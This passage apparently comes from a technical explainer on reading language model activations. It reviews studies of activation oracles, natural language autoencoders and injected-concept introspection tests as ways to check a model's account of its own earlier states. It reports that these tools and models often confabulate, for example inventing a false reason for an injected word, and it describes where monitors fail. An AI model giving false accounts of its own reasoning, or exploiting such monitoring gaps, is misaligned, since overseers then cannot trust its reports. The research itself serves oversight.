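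A list of candidates helps here too. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) found that scoring every possible secret word was more accurate than the other methods they compared, for all four oracles tested. Its confidence scores also best separated right answers from wrong ones. But an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes concepts that are present in an activation but that a fine-tuned oracle fails to put into words.

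### Why a successful round trip doesn't make a description true

Natural language autoencoders are trained using a version of the fourth test. One model describes an activation, and another tries to rebuild it from the description alone. In Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

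False descriptions can still support a good reconstruction. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* reports an experiment in which researchers first taught an autoencoder to make deliberately false statements about each text. After the full training, it captured 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for one that started from sensible descriptions. Only 0.7% of the first autoencoder's claims were plausible, and even the second's figure was just 7.6%. One likely reason for the good reconstructions is that both autoencoders usually quoted the text's last token correctly, and that token alone helps a lot.

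Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found a similar mixture in four autoencoders that Anthropic released. The source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims in their descriptions. In an example from a Qwen autoencoder, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave it as Kristopher Ellis. But another model, reading only the descriptions, picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

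Lek and colleagues checked that this wasn't just a matter of topic by comparing each description with the description of a very similar text that had a different answer. For instance, one text might say that Alice lent Bob a book and the other that Bob lent Alice a book. In the autoencoders they trained themselves, the matching description made the correct answer more probable than the other description did, so it contained details of that particular text. An investigator can learn something from such descriptions even though she can't trust most of their individual claims.

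The problem arises partly because the training rewards a single best reconstruction. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and a description correctly rules out east and west. The average of north and south is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the best single guess doesn't change and the description earns no extra reward. Lek and colleagues instead trained their autoencoder to model the whole range of activations compatible with a description, as in the fifth test. Descriptions kept much of their usefulness, and false claims increased less during training.

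Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also applied the sixth test. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, and the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. In about half the attempts, the model changed its rhyme to match.

A change that promotes the word "mouse" might make the model write it without altering any plan. In a more convincing experiment, the system prompt indicated a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit didn't name any number. This shows the descriptions can capture something that influences the output, but it doesn't validate every claim in them. Fraser-Taliente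 and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on their other evaluations.

Different verbalizers can also disagree about the same activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared an activation oracle with an autoencoder and found that their answers shared only a minority of their concepts.

### Asking a model about its own earlier states

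The engineer could also ask the model what it was doing before the change. If its cache is intact, its attention can draw on the keys and values stored at earlier tokens, which depend on the hidden states at the time and aren't in the log. Rerunning the forward pass would normally give her the same information, but if someone altered the hidden states during the run, the cache may be the only remaining trace.

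*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, tested whether models can report such changes. To get a vector that represents a concept, Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it prepared to talk about a word, then subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one. Lindsey added the vector to the model's hidden state in some trials and injected nothing in the control trials.

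With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. The released models had no false positives in 100 control trials. Injection also didn't lead to more "yes" answers to unrelated questions. Random vectors had to be much larger to produce any reports, and then did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

At these rates, a denial is very weak evidence that no injection occurred. Suppose a model reports a fifth of injections and never gives a false alarm. If half of all runs contain an injection, a denial lowers the probability of one from 50% to only 44%. A positive report is much stronger evidence here, but it is less likely to be correct when injections are rare. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, if one run in 1,000 contained an injection, fewer than one report in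 100 would be correct.

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested an earlier state more directly. He put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. But if he had injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that word, the model more often said the word was intentional. Injecting the concept after the word had no similar effect. The answer therefore depended on the earlier activations, but the claim of intent was false, and the model made up a reason for choosing the word.

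### Detecting a change after it has ended

In Lindsey's main experiment, the injection continued while the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B built its cache for the first turn of a conversation. The text of that turn was the same in every trial. They then stopped the injection and asked the model about it, so any trace had to come from the cache.

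With a plain question, the probability of "yes" rose only from 0.2% without an injection to 0.3% with one. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, it rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. The same document lowered the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 75% to 38%, where guessing would give 50%. A model's report can depend as much on the wording of the prompt as on what is in the cache.

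Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also read the Qwen model's intermediate layers through its output map. When they injected a concept, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layer 60 of 64, then dropped sharply before the output. When they asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected, its answers carried up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the correct one. It almost always identified programming but never identified cats or bread.

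The gap between the information in a model's activations and what the model reports can be even larger. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. Early in training, a simple classifier located the sentence from the activations with 98.3% accuracy, while the model's answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of the base model's training, its answers were 89.6% accurate, but only 37.7% accurate when the researchers made the change six layers later. Even in an untrained network, the classifier scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled its labels.

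Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, found part of the mechanism that turns such information into a report. In three models, one group of attention heads affected whether the model reported any change, and another helped select the position it named. Resetting the first group often suppressed the report even when the second still supplied a position. When the researchers redirected the second group's attention to a position without the injection, the model most often named that position.

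Training can also discourage reports. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which removing activation directions associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from zero to 7.3%.

### What a positive report detects

A model that reports an injection might have noticed only that something is unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections too. When they were offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of intervention apart. A report of tampering might therefore be a reaction to something strange in the log.

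Singh and colleagues also ran a blind test on earlier experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own hidden states. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models, so success in those experiments didn't require access to hidden states.

When a model has to name an injected concept, it may again guess from its priors instead of reporting its earlier state. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models often noticed an injection but named the wrong concept, frequently "apple". If a tester injects only common words, such guesses could be right by chance and be mistaken for successful reading. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues show that some information about the concept can survive, so the failure isn't universal.

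Yes-or-no questions have a similar weakness. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) found that an injection made small models more likely to answer "yes" whatever the question was. Asking the model which of several sentences the researchers had altered avoids this bias. Random injections are also an imperfect control. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) points out that researchers usually give the random vector the same size as the concept vector, but two vectors of equal size can disrupt a model by different amounts.

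In all these experiments, the researchers knew what they had injected, but the engineer doesn't know what the hidden states contained during an ordinary run. If the model's explanation is that it changed the code to fix a security flaw, she can give the same log to a different model and ask it for an explanation. If she gets the same one, the text alone is enough to produce it. If she has the original model's weights, she can also alter its hidden states from before the change, keep the text the same and ask again. If the explanation stays the same whatever she alters, she has no reason to treat it as a record of those states. If it changes, it depends on those states, but it could still be false, as the model's story about the bread was.
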